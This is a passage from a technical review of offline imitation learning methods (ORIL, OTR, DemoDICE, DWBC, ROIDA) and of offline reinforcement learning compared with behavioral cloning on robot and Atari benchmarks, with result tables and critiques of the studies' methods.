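The supplementary data may contain successful episodes, and a classifier that followed step 1 perfectly would give them a reward of 0. ORIL corrects for this with positive-unlabeled learning. If a share η of the supplementary states is as good as the expert's, the loss on the bad states is approximately

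(average of −log(1 − R) over the supplementary data) − η · (average of −log(1 − R) over the demonstrations).

The subtraction cancels the penalty for giving good supplementary states a high reward.

Step 3 uses offline reinforcement learning to learn a Q function from these rewards, and applies BC's loss to a recorded action only if that action has a higher Q value than one drawn from the current policy. ORIL therefore also trains its final policy with a form of BC, using the reward to determine which actions to copy. Because Q includes future rewards, ORIL can copy an action in an unfamiliar state if that action leads back to states like the expert's.

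Żołna and colleagues tested ORIL on four tasks with a simulated robot arm, using camera images as the states. About a quarter of each task's 8,000 episodes were successful, and between 161 and 298 of those served as demonstrations. The table gives average returns over three random seeds for two of the tasks, sliding a block and stacking a banana.

| Task | BC, demonstrations | BC, all data | Flat reward | ORIL | True reward |
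|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slide | 181 | 103 | 58 | 214 | 312 |
| Stack banana | 129 | 210 | 208 | 257 | 300 |

To separate the effect of the learned reward from that of the extra data, the flat-reward version used the same data and offline reinforcement learning as ORIL but gave every demonstration step a reward of 1 and every other step 0. It did no better than BC on all the data in the banana task, and worse than both versions of BC in the sliding task. The extra data therefore helped only when its reward labels were better. Without the correction for successful supplementary episodes, ORIL also scored slightly below BC on the sliding task (173 to 181).

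However, a flat reward isn't neutral, because it assigns no value even to successful supplementary episodes. The ablation shows that good labels work better than bad ones, but not whether a learned Q function selects actions better than the classifier would if BC used its output directly as a weight.

In nine other control tasks, with between 1 and 53 demonstrations, ORIL beat both versions of BC on five, roughly matched the version trained on all the data on three, and lost on one. Żołna and colleagues then doubled the data for four of the tasks by adding episodes from poor policies. On a walking task, BC's return fell from 396 to 248, while ORIL's barely changed, from 829 to 836. But ORIL lost 27 percent of its return on a humanoid running task, so its filter didn't exclude all the bad data.

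### Rewards from distance

A reward can also come directly from the distance between states, without a classifier. *Optimal Transport for Offline Imitation Learning* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) uses optimal transport, which rearranges one pile of material into the shape of another with the least total movement, measured as weight times distance. Here, the piles are the states of a supplementary trajectory and those of an expert trajectory, with the weight spread evenly within each. The method, Optimal Transport Reward (OTR), gives each supplementary state a reward equal to minus its share of that total.

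Suppose the expert passes through positions 0, 5 and 10 on a line, and another trajectory passes through 0, 1 and 2. The matching with the lowest total squared distance pairs 0 with 0, 1 with 5 and 2 with 10, for squared distances of 0, 16 and 64. The last state gets a very low reward because some state in the trajectory has to be paired with the expert's state at 10. A simpler rule would use the squared distance to the nearest expert state, which gives 0, 1 and 4.

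Luo and colleagues used OTR to add reward labels to D4RL datasets, then ran implicit Q-learning (IQL), an existing offline reinforcement learning method. They report that with one demonstration, this consistently matched the performance of IQL trained on the true reward.

Dong, Omori and Ross (2026), in *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations*, tested whether the matching is necessary by comparing OTR with the nearest-state rule and two rules that take time into account. TemporalOT allows matches only between states at similar times, and segment matching uses the nearest expert state in the corresponding part of the expert's trajectory. Each rule used one demonstration, the highest-scoring trajectory in the dataset. The table shows the average normalized score per dataset, with IQL and ten random seeds.

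| Tasks | BC | OTR | TemporalOT | Segment matching | Nearest state | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion (9 datasets) | 50.4 | 73.5 | 77.3 | 78.7 | 75.5 | 78.8 |
| AntMaze (6 datasets) | 17.2 | 64.2 | 63.8 | 64.0 | 67.3 | 65.1 |
| Robot hand (8 datasets) | 16.1 | 17.1 | 17.5 | 16.7 | 16.1 | 18.5 |

The nearest-state rule did about as well as optimal transport. When Dong and colleagues repeated the locomotion experiments with ReBRAC, a stronger offline reinforcement learning method, all four rules averaged about 84, compared with 88.5 for the true reward. They tuned two settings separately for each rule and reported the best result, which a learner without rollouts could not have done.

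As the number of demonstrations rose from 1 to 20, performance fell with the purely distance-based rewards, OTR and the nearest-state rule, but not with the two rules that take time into account. With many demonstrations, almost any state is close to an expert state from some stage of the task, so distance alone no longer indicates progress.

The large margins over BC on locomotion and AntMaze are difficult to interpret. Dong and colleagues took the BC scores from another paper, where BC apparently imitated each whole dataset. On the HalfCheetah medium-expert data, for example, it scored 56, compared with 42 on medium data and 91 for IQL with the true reward. Unlike BC, the other methods were given information about which trajectory was best, and that alone might have been enough for a BC variant to pick out the expert half.

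### Correcting the occupancy

DemoDICE, which Kim and colleagues published in 2022, extends ValueDICE to supplementary data. Let dᴸ, dᴱ and dᵁ be the occupancies of the learner, the expert and the supplementary data. According to *CEIL* (2023), DemoDICE maximizes

−KL(dᴸ, dᴱ) − α · KL(dᴸ, dᵁ),

where α sets how close the learner must stay to the supplementary data. Rearranging the logarithms gives an equivalent expression:

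(average of log(dᴱ/dᵁ) over the learner's pairs) − (1 + α) · KL(dᴸ, dᵁ).

The first term is the learner's average reward if each pair earns log(dᴱ/dᵁ). A pair that is ten times as common in the expert's data earns about 2.3, and one that is ten times rarer earns about −2.3. DemoDICE can therefore work in three stages, which *Semi-Supervised Cross-Domain Imitation Learning* (2026) sets out: a classifier estimates this reward, a second network ν learns the corresponding values, and the policy trains by weighted BC. The weight of a recorded pair is proportional to

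exp[(r(s, a) + γν(s′) − ν(s)) / (1 + α)].

This weight depends partly on the state an action leads to. Suppose two recorded actions in the same state both have a reward of −2 because the expert never took either. One leads to a state with a value of 3 and the other to a state with a value of −1. With α near 0 and γ near 1, the first action gets about 55 times the weight of the second, whereas weights based on the classifier alone would be equal.

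The term that keeps the learner close to the supplementary data hinders learning if those data are very poor, so *Offline Imitation Learning with Suboptimal Demonstrations via Relaxed Distribution Matching* (2023) replaces it with a looser constraint.

### Weighted cloning

Discriminator-Weighted Behavioral Cloning (DWBC), introduced by Xu and colleagues in 2022, uses a classifier's output to weight recorded actions in BC's loss. It trains the classifier with the same positive-unlabeled correction as ORIL. *Offline Imitation Learning with Variational Counterfactual Reasoning* (2023) explains that the classifier also receives the log-probability that the current policy assigns to the action. DWBC trains the policy and classifier together, without a value function.

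*Theoretical Analysis of Offline Imitation With Supplementary Dataset* (2023) points out that the classifier is not guaranteed to estimate how common a pair is in the expert's data because of this extra input. Its method, WBCU, trains an ordinary classifier on state-action pairs, converts the output into an estimate of the ratio between the two datasets' densities, and uses that ratio as the weight. WBCU did well both when the supplement was a noisy version of the expert's behavior and when it was a complete training history. DemoDICE and DWBC each did well in only one of these cases.

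Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Offline Imitation Learning from Diverse Auxiliary Data*, ran several of these methods on the same data. Their own method, ROIDA, combines weighting with a value function. It uses a classifier to give each state-action pair a reward of log(d/(1 − d)), where d is the classifier's output. ROIDA trains the policy on three terms. The first is BC on the demonstrations. The second is BC on supplementary pairs with a reward above 1 (d above about 0.73), weighted by the reward. The third favors actions with a high Q under the same reward.

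The table shows the hardest condition. The learner had 5 expert trajectories for each locomotion task and 50 for each of the last four tasks, which use a robot hand. The added data was 1,000 trajectories, taken from a random policy for locomotion and from mixed, lower-quality recordings for the hand, with no expert trajectories included. Scores are normalized and averaged over five random seeds.

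| Task | BC, demonstrations | BC, all data | DemoDICE | ORIL | DWBC | ROIDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 67.2 | 2.1 | 38.6 | 3.8 | 72.0 | 84.6 |
| HalfCheetah | 8.7 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 9.0 | 15.9 |
| Walker2d | 103.1 | 1.4 | 105.1 | 0.7 | 106.5 | 108.7 |
| Ant | 58.8 | 31.5 | 49.9 | 38.3 | 61.3 | 65.7 |
| Pen | 73.9 | 10.1 | 58.7 | 35.8 | 88.5 | 102.6 |
| Door | 5.6 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.0 | 9.8 |
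| Hammer | 73.3 | 0.3 | 7.6 | 0.3 | 81.8 | 118.3 |
| Relocate | 33.0 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 8.4 | 35.1 | 59.7 |

ORIL scored lower than BC trained on the demonstrations in all eight tasks, and DemoDICE scored lower in seven. Weighted BC did at least as well as BC on every task, although most of its gains are smaller than the variation between seeds. ROIDA had the highest average on every task, and its gains were clearest on the hand tasks. The HalfCheetah gain is doubtful because Ghosh and colleagues report BC's score with the same five demonstrations as 8.7 in one table and 14.5 in another.

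ORIL failed in these experiments but succeeded on the robot arm, where it had over a hundred demonstrations per task and about a quarter of the added episodes were successful. Here it had few demonstrations, and none of the added episodes were successful. Different implementations may also have contributed to the difference.

### Quality and coverage of the supplement

Ghosh and colleagues also added a few expert trajectories to the supplement without marking them. Five were enough to raise DWBC's score from 9 to 21 on HalfCheetah, and 50 raised it from 35 to 63 on the ball-relocation task. ROIDA depended less on these trajectories; its score on the same task rose from 60 to 72. DemoDICE improved from 39 to 69 on Hopper and from 59 to 77 on the pen task, but barely changed on Ant or the other three hand tasks.

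Finding a few useful trajectories among a thousand is difficult for a classifier. *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (2026) reports that a large imbalance between the expert and supplementary datasets can bias the boundary between them, which makes the weights unreliable. The paper adds a regularization term to correct the bias.

Even an accurate classifier can discard useful data. *Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations via Meta-Learning An Action Ranker* (2024) considers added trajectories that are good but lie outside the region the expert visited. Weights based on similarity to the expert would be small for all of them, so the policy would learn almost entirely from the demonstrations. The paper instead proposes weighting an action by its estimated advantage over the learner's current behavior. This reintroduces some value estimation, since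 judging whether an action is an improvement requires estimating its consequences.

Which data are worth adding therefore depends on the method. Weighted BC needs data with actions worth copying, while a method with a transition model or a value function needs data covering the states between those the learner reaches by mistake and those the expert visits. Random-policy data probably include few of these states in a task like Hopper, where a random policy soon makes the robot fall.

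### Gains from the reward and gains from the data

ROIDA's ablations come closest to separating the contributions of copying and planning. In one, Ghosh and colleagues removed the weighted BC on supplementary pairs but kept BC on the demonstrations and the Q term, so the method still learned from the consequences of supplementary actions but no longer copied them.

| Task | BC, demonstrations | ROIDA without weighted BC | Full ROIDA |
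|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 67.2 | 41.7 | 84.6 |
| HalfCheetah | 8.7 | 9.4 | 15.9 |
| Walker2d | 103.1 | 87.7 | 108.7 |
| Ant | 58.8 | 57.4 | 65.7 |

When the added data came from a random policy, the Q term without weighted BC gave no clear gain over plain BC and may have hurt performance, although the Hopper score varied by about 40 points between seeds. ROIDA therefore needed weighted BC for its advantage, but the Q term may still have helped in combination with it. Testing that would require an ablation with weighted BC and no Q term, which Ghosh and colleagues did not run. DWBC is the closest substitute, but its classifier and weights also differ from ROIDA's.

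A few more demonstrations can help as much as a large supplement. BC scored 80 on Ant and 26 on HalfCheetah with seven expert trajectories and no supplement. ROIDA scored 77 and 25 with five expert trajectories plus a supplement of 1,000 random and five expert trajectories. On Hopper, ROIDA did better, scoring 88 to BC's 79. If an expert can record two more episodes, that may be simpler than adding a classifier, a value function and their settings.

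The strongest evidence for planning comes from AntMaze, where a four-legged robot must walk through a maze to a goal. On the four datasets from the medium and large mazes, BC succeeded in less than 1 percent of attempts. With nearest-state rewards from one successful trajectory, IQL succeeded in 48 to 74 percent, about as often as with the true reward. A value function can connect parts of different trajectories, for example by learning that one trajectory leads to a corridor from which another reaches the goal. Weighting by similarity to the demonstration would give little weight to the first trajectory if the demonstration took a different route to that corridor. But Dong and colleagues did not test BC trained on the successful trajectory alone, or DWBC, so how much of this gain comes from planning is unknown.

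## Offline learning when the true reward is given

When offline IRL produces a poor policy, the cause could be the inferred reward or the policy optimization. Supplying the true reward rules out the first cause and reduces the problem to ordinary offline reinforcement learning (offline RL). Comparing offline RL with BC on the same data therefore gives a rough idea of how much offline IRL could improve on BC if it inferred the reward correctly.

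An inferred reward can be more useful than the true one, so results with the true reward aren't a strict upper limit. In many of these experiments, the true reward is 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. If success comes after 100 steps, the learner's estimate for the first action depends on 99 later estimates, and an error in any of them can make it wrong. An inferred reward can give feedback at every step. *Using Non-Expert Data to Robustify Imitation Learning via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, uses only a reward of 1 for transitions that came from the expert and 0 for all others. Such a reward also contains information about the expert's actions, which the true reward lacks. This may be why inferred rewards sometimes matched or slightly beat the true reward in the D4RL experiments.

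### What a known reward can guarantee

Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, compare guarantees for the two approaches. They assume finitely many states and a total reward of at most 1 per episode, which fits tasks that simply succeed or fail. N is the number of recorded transitions, not trajectories. C\* is MILO's coverage ratio with the optimal policy in place of the expert, so C\* = 1 if the data come from the optimal policy. Up to constants and logarithms, the bounds on the gap are

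BC: (C\* − 1)H/2 + |S|H/N

Offline RL: √(C\*|S|H/N) + C\*|S|H/N.

The offline RL algorithm estimates the transitions from the recorded data, subtracts a penalty from the reward of rarely recorded actions, and then plans using the estimated transitions and penalized rewards. Behavioral cloning (BC) copies the demonstrator's mistakes along with the good actions, and more data doesn't reduce the error that comes from those mistakes.

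With 100 states, H = 100 and a million transitions from the optimal policy, the upper bound is 0.01 for BC and 0.11 for offline RL. If C\* rises to 1.01, which means that at most about 1 percent of the data shows actions the optimal policy would not take, BC's bound rises to 0.51 and offline RL's barely changes. BC's guarantee is therefore sensitive to a few mistakes in the data, although BC may actually lose less than the bound.

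For C\* = 1, Kumar and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order |S|H/N for every offline learner, including one that knows the reward. BC reaches this bound up to logarithmic factors, so knowing the reward doesn't help in the worst case beyond those factors. With n demonstrations of H steps each, N = nH and the bound becomes |S|/n, in line with the horizon-free rate for sparse rewards.

### Long tasks with few critical states

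Kumar and colleagues argue that many practical tasks are easier than the worst case because only a few states require a precise action. A robot arm can approach an object in many ways but must close its gripper precisely. They call a state non-critical if it has a large set of actions that each lose at most ε/H compared with the best one. Choosing any of these actions at every step loses at most ε over the episode. In the cliff task, by contrast, every state is critical.

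Suppose a robot has to cross a building in 100 steps and earns a reward of 1 if it arrives. For 98 steps it is in a wide hall, where eight of ten directions keep it on course and the other two lead into a stairwell, which ends the episode. The remaining two steps are doorways, where only one direction works. A learner that is reliable in the hall but errs at 1 percent of doorways succeeds 98 percent of the time. If all 100 steps were doorways, it would succeed 37 percent of the time. Having few critical states, like these doorways, therefore helps BC too.

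Knowing the reward helps when the recordings contain mistakes. Suppose the demonstrator always gets through the doorways but enters a stairwell on 0.1 percent of hall steps. It then succeeds in about 91 percent of episodes. A BC policy that reproduces its action probabilities has the same success rate, however many demonstrations there are. A learner with the reward can identify which recorded directions ended in a stairwell, and it needs only one good direction in each hall state. After two visits to a state, the chance that both recorded directions were bad is one in a million, so this learner could succeed almost every time.

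In this example, BC could get the same gain simply by taking the most common recorded direction instead of sampling, or by dropping the 9 percent of demonstrations that failed. Kumar and colleagues call the second method filtered BC and point out that it leaves less data to learn from. Offline RL has a clearer advantage if success requires joining parts of different trajectories, including failed ones.

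Their formal result is that with about one critical state per episode, offline RL has a smaller worst-case gap than BC. But its assumptions are hard to reconcile. The proof requires C\* ≤ 1 + 1/N, which allows on average less than one recorded transition with an action the optimal policy would never take, and it also requires every action to appear at least a minimum number of times in every state. Both conditions can hold only if nearly every action is optimal. The argument is more convincing for data with a range of actions, which clean demonstrations lack.

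Kumar and colleagues also claim that offline RL with noisy data can beat BC with the same amount of expert data on long tasks. This is plausible for the same reason that supplementary data can help an imitator, but the proof adds little support. It compares a performance gap of order √H for offline RL with one of order H for BC. When the total reward in an episode is at most 1, the gap cannot exceed 1, so a bound of order √H is uninformative for long horizons. The claim therefore depends on the experiments.

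### Experiments with a tuned algorithm

Kumar and colleagues first tested simple versions of the algorithms on 10 × 10 grids where 10 percent of moves go astray. Trajectories in these grids contained one critical state, three, or only critical states. BC did best with data from the optimal policy. Offline RL did better when the recordings started from different positions than the test episodes, or when they included random behavior.

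The experiments on larger tasks used conservative Q-learning (CQL), which learns a Q function while lowering its value estimates for actions missing from the data. The tasks gave a reward only for success. In three of them, a simulated robot arm had to open a drawer and grasp an object, sometimes after clearing an obstruction. The expert data for each were 5,000 successful attempts by a scripted policy, and the noisy data were 5,000 attempts by a less reliable version of the script. Other scripts generated the maze data, and people recorded the demonstrations for a simulated robot hand. The table gives scores in percent.

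| Task | Source of data | BC, expert data | CQL, expert data, untuned | CQL, expert data, tuned | CQL, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, no obstruction | Script | 33.2 | 22.8 | 51.9 | 92.4 |
| Drawer behind an open drawer | Script | 17.4 | 20.0 | 49.7 | 90.3 |
| Drawer behind an object | Script | 14.5 | 12.3 | 23.5 | 85.7 |
| Medium maze | Script | 53.2 | 20.8 | 55.9 | – |
| Large maze | Script | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | – |
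| Hammer | People | 71.0 | 62.5 | 78.1 | – |
| Door | People | 86.3 | 70.3 | 79.1 | – |
| Pen | People | 73.0 | 64.0 | 74.1 | – |
| Relocate a ball | People | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | – |

Untuned CQL beat BC on only one of the nine tasks. After tuning, it was clearly better on the drawer tasks, but its differences from BC on the human data were within the variation between runs. The gains were by far the largest on noisy data, but they depend on knowing which attempts failed, and an IRL method would have to infer that. Kumar and colleagues also didn't train BC on only the successful noisy attempts, so some of the improvement may come from more varied starting points for copying.

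They repeated the comparison on seven Atari games with a million transitions each. The expert data came from the end of another agent's training. In the noisy data, half the transitions came from early in training instead. CQL trained on either dataset outscored BC trained on the expert data in five of the seven games. On Asterix, for example, BC scored 41, while CQL scored 80 with the expert data and 158 with the noisy data. BC did better on Pong and Q\*bert.

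With the noisy Atari data, CQL also beat a compromise between the two approaches in five games, even though the compromise's settings were chosen using online rollouts. The compromise estimates the value of the demonstrator's policy and then shifts the cloned policy once toward actions with higher values. The result suggests that improving the policy repeatedly can be worthwhile when the data contain a lot of poor behavior.

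Kumar and colleagues tuned CQL without rollouts by watching its average Q-values during training. On the robot-hand tasks, the values kept falling, which they took as a sign of overfitting. They added a regularizer called dropout, which randomly switched off 40 percent of the Q network's units during training, and chose the first saved version after the values peaked. On the mazes and Atari games, the values leveled off, which they took as a sign of underfitting, so they added a different regularizer that helps the network use more of its capacity. For BC, they used rollouts to pick the best version, which gave BC an advantage. However, CQL's starting settings came from earlier work on the same kinds of tasks, which may have used rollouts to choose them.

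### Robot tasks demonstrated by people

Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, reached a much less favorable conclusion about offline RL. Their benchmark, robomimic, has five simulated tasks:

- Lift: pick up a cube.
- Can: move a can into a bin.
- Square: place a square nut on a rod.
- Transport: use two arms to fetch a hammer, hand it over and deliver it.
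- Tool Hang: assemble a frame and hang a wrench on it.

People controlled the arms remotely. For each task, one experienced operator recorded 200 demonstrations. For every task except Tool Hang, six operators of varying skill also recorded 50 each. For Lift and Can, Mandlekar and colleagues added 300 machine-generated trajectories from each of many versions of a policy saved during training.

The offline RL methods received a reward of 1 for completing the task. Batch-Constrained Q-learning (BCQ) chooses only among actions that are likely under a model of the data. IRIS combines a value function with a policy that has memory. BC-RNN is BC with a recurrent network, which retains information from earlier observations. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three seeds, for learners given the exact object positions.

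| Task and data | BC | BC-RNN | BCQ | CQL | IRIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift, machine | 65.3 | 70.7 | 91.3 | 64.0 | 96.0 |
| Can, machine | 64.7 | 68.7 | 75.3 | 1.3 | 48.0 |
| Can, one operator | 95.3 | 100.0 | 88.7 | 38.0 | 100.0 |
| Square, one operator | 78.7 | 84.0 | 50.0 | 5.3 | 78.7 |
| Transport, one operator | 17.3 | 71.3 | 7.3 | 0.0 | 41.3 |
| Tool Hang, one operator | 29.3 | 19.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.3 |
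| Can, six operators | 86.0 | 100.0 | 62.7 | 22.0 | 92.7 |
| Square, six operators | 52.7 | 78.0 | 14.0 | 0.7 | 52.7 |
| Transport, six operators | 11.3 | 65.3 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 10.7 |

BCQ beat both versions of BC on the machine data but lost to both on all the human data shown. No method failed more completely than CQL. Memory made a large difference on Transport but not on Tool Hang.

Mandlekar and colleagues also built a dataset where knowing the reward should have given a decisive advantage. One operator recorded two demonstrations from each of 100 starting positions on the Can task, placing the can in the bin in one and tossing it outside in the other. BC succeeded 64 percent of the time, BC-RNN 70, BCQ 45, CQL 6 and IRIS 75. Only IRIS beat BC-RNN, and its margin was no larger than about the variation between seeds. Filtered BC would have had 100 successful demonstrations to copy. BC-RNN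 reached 99 percent on the same task with 100 demonstrations from the two best of the six operators, though those demonstrations were probably recorded under different conditions.

Adding weaker demonstrations didn't help offline RL either. On Square, adding 100 demonstrations from the two least experienced operators to 100 from the best two lowered BCQ's success rate from 32 to 15 percent. BC's also fell, from 59 to 47 percent, while BC-RNN's rose from 66 to 73. Demonstrations from less skilled people evidently don't provide the same benefit as those from the noisy scripts in the drawer tasks.

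### Why the results differ

The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Both found offline RL competitive with BC or better on machine-generated data, and neither found a clear advantage over BC on human data, apart from the small one for IRIS. These results don't explain why human data are harder for offline RL, or why CQL did much worse in robomimic than on the human demonstrations for the robot hand.

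One possible reason is that people don't choose each action from the current situation alone. An operator who has started to reach around an obstacle on the left will usually continue on the left. BCQ and CQL had no memory, which may explain why they did worse than BC-RNN, but not why they did worse than plain BC, which also had no memory.

*Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (Park and Levine, 2026) studied this property with scripts that plan a smooth, randomly chosen path and then follow it. The scripts can generate unlimited data, so a shortage of demonstrations can't explain the results. On two manipulation tasks, BC policies that chose one action at a time failed almost completely, while policies that chose 25 at a time (action chunking) worked well. When the script made a new plan at every step, the difference shrank but didn't disappear. BCQ and CQL may have had a similar problem in robomimic,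 but Park and Levine did not test any RL methods.

Their results also qualify robomimic's finding that memory helps. Giving the policy a history of recent states reduced its training loss but could lower its success rate. The policy may have learned to repeat its previous action, or encountered unfamiliar histories when it ran on its own. The benefit of BC-RNN therefore may not carry over to other architectures and tasks.

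Narrow coverage is another likely cause. Data from saved versions of a policy in training includes good and bad actions in similar states, so a value function trained on it can estimate how their consequences differ. Demonstrations from skilled operators offer few such comparisons. The paired Can demonstrations include failures, but cover only two ways of acting from each starting position.

Offline RL also has to estimate the values of unrecorded actions. In the single-arm robomimic tasks, each action is seven continuous numbers, so nearly every alternative to a recorded action is new. Suppose ten unrecorded actions are each worth 0.5 and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest estimate will average about 0.65, and a learner that uses it as the state's value will also overestimate the action that led to that state. CQL counters this by lowering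 the values of unrecorded actions, but Kumar and colleagues found that its Q-values could become extremely negative on the human robot-hand data. BC avoids both problems because it doesn't compare values. An offline IRL method that optimizes its inferred reward with CQL would face them even if the reward were exactly right.

Tuning could explain some of CQL's poor performance. On one drawer task, it raised CQL's score from 20 to 50 percent, a larger change than most of the differences between BC and offline RL on expert data. Kumar and colleagues did not try their tuning procedure on robomimic. Mandlekar and colleagues tested 40 saved versions from each run in the simulator and reported the best one for every method, so a poor choice of stopping point can't explain CQL's performance. The results date from 2021. *RoMAN-Flow* (2026) applies a newer offline RL method to camera images from the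 six-operator Lift, Can and Square data, so the scores of BCQ and CQL are not necessarily the limit of what offline RL can do there.

BC is also hard to tune without rollouts. When Mandlekar and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, or the last one, its success rate was 10 to 100 percent lower than the best checkpoint's. Park and Levine found that BC's success rate could keep rising long after its validation loss had started to increase. Stopping at the lowest loss would therefore have made BC look much worse than it was, and could make an inverse method appear to beat it.
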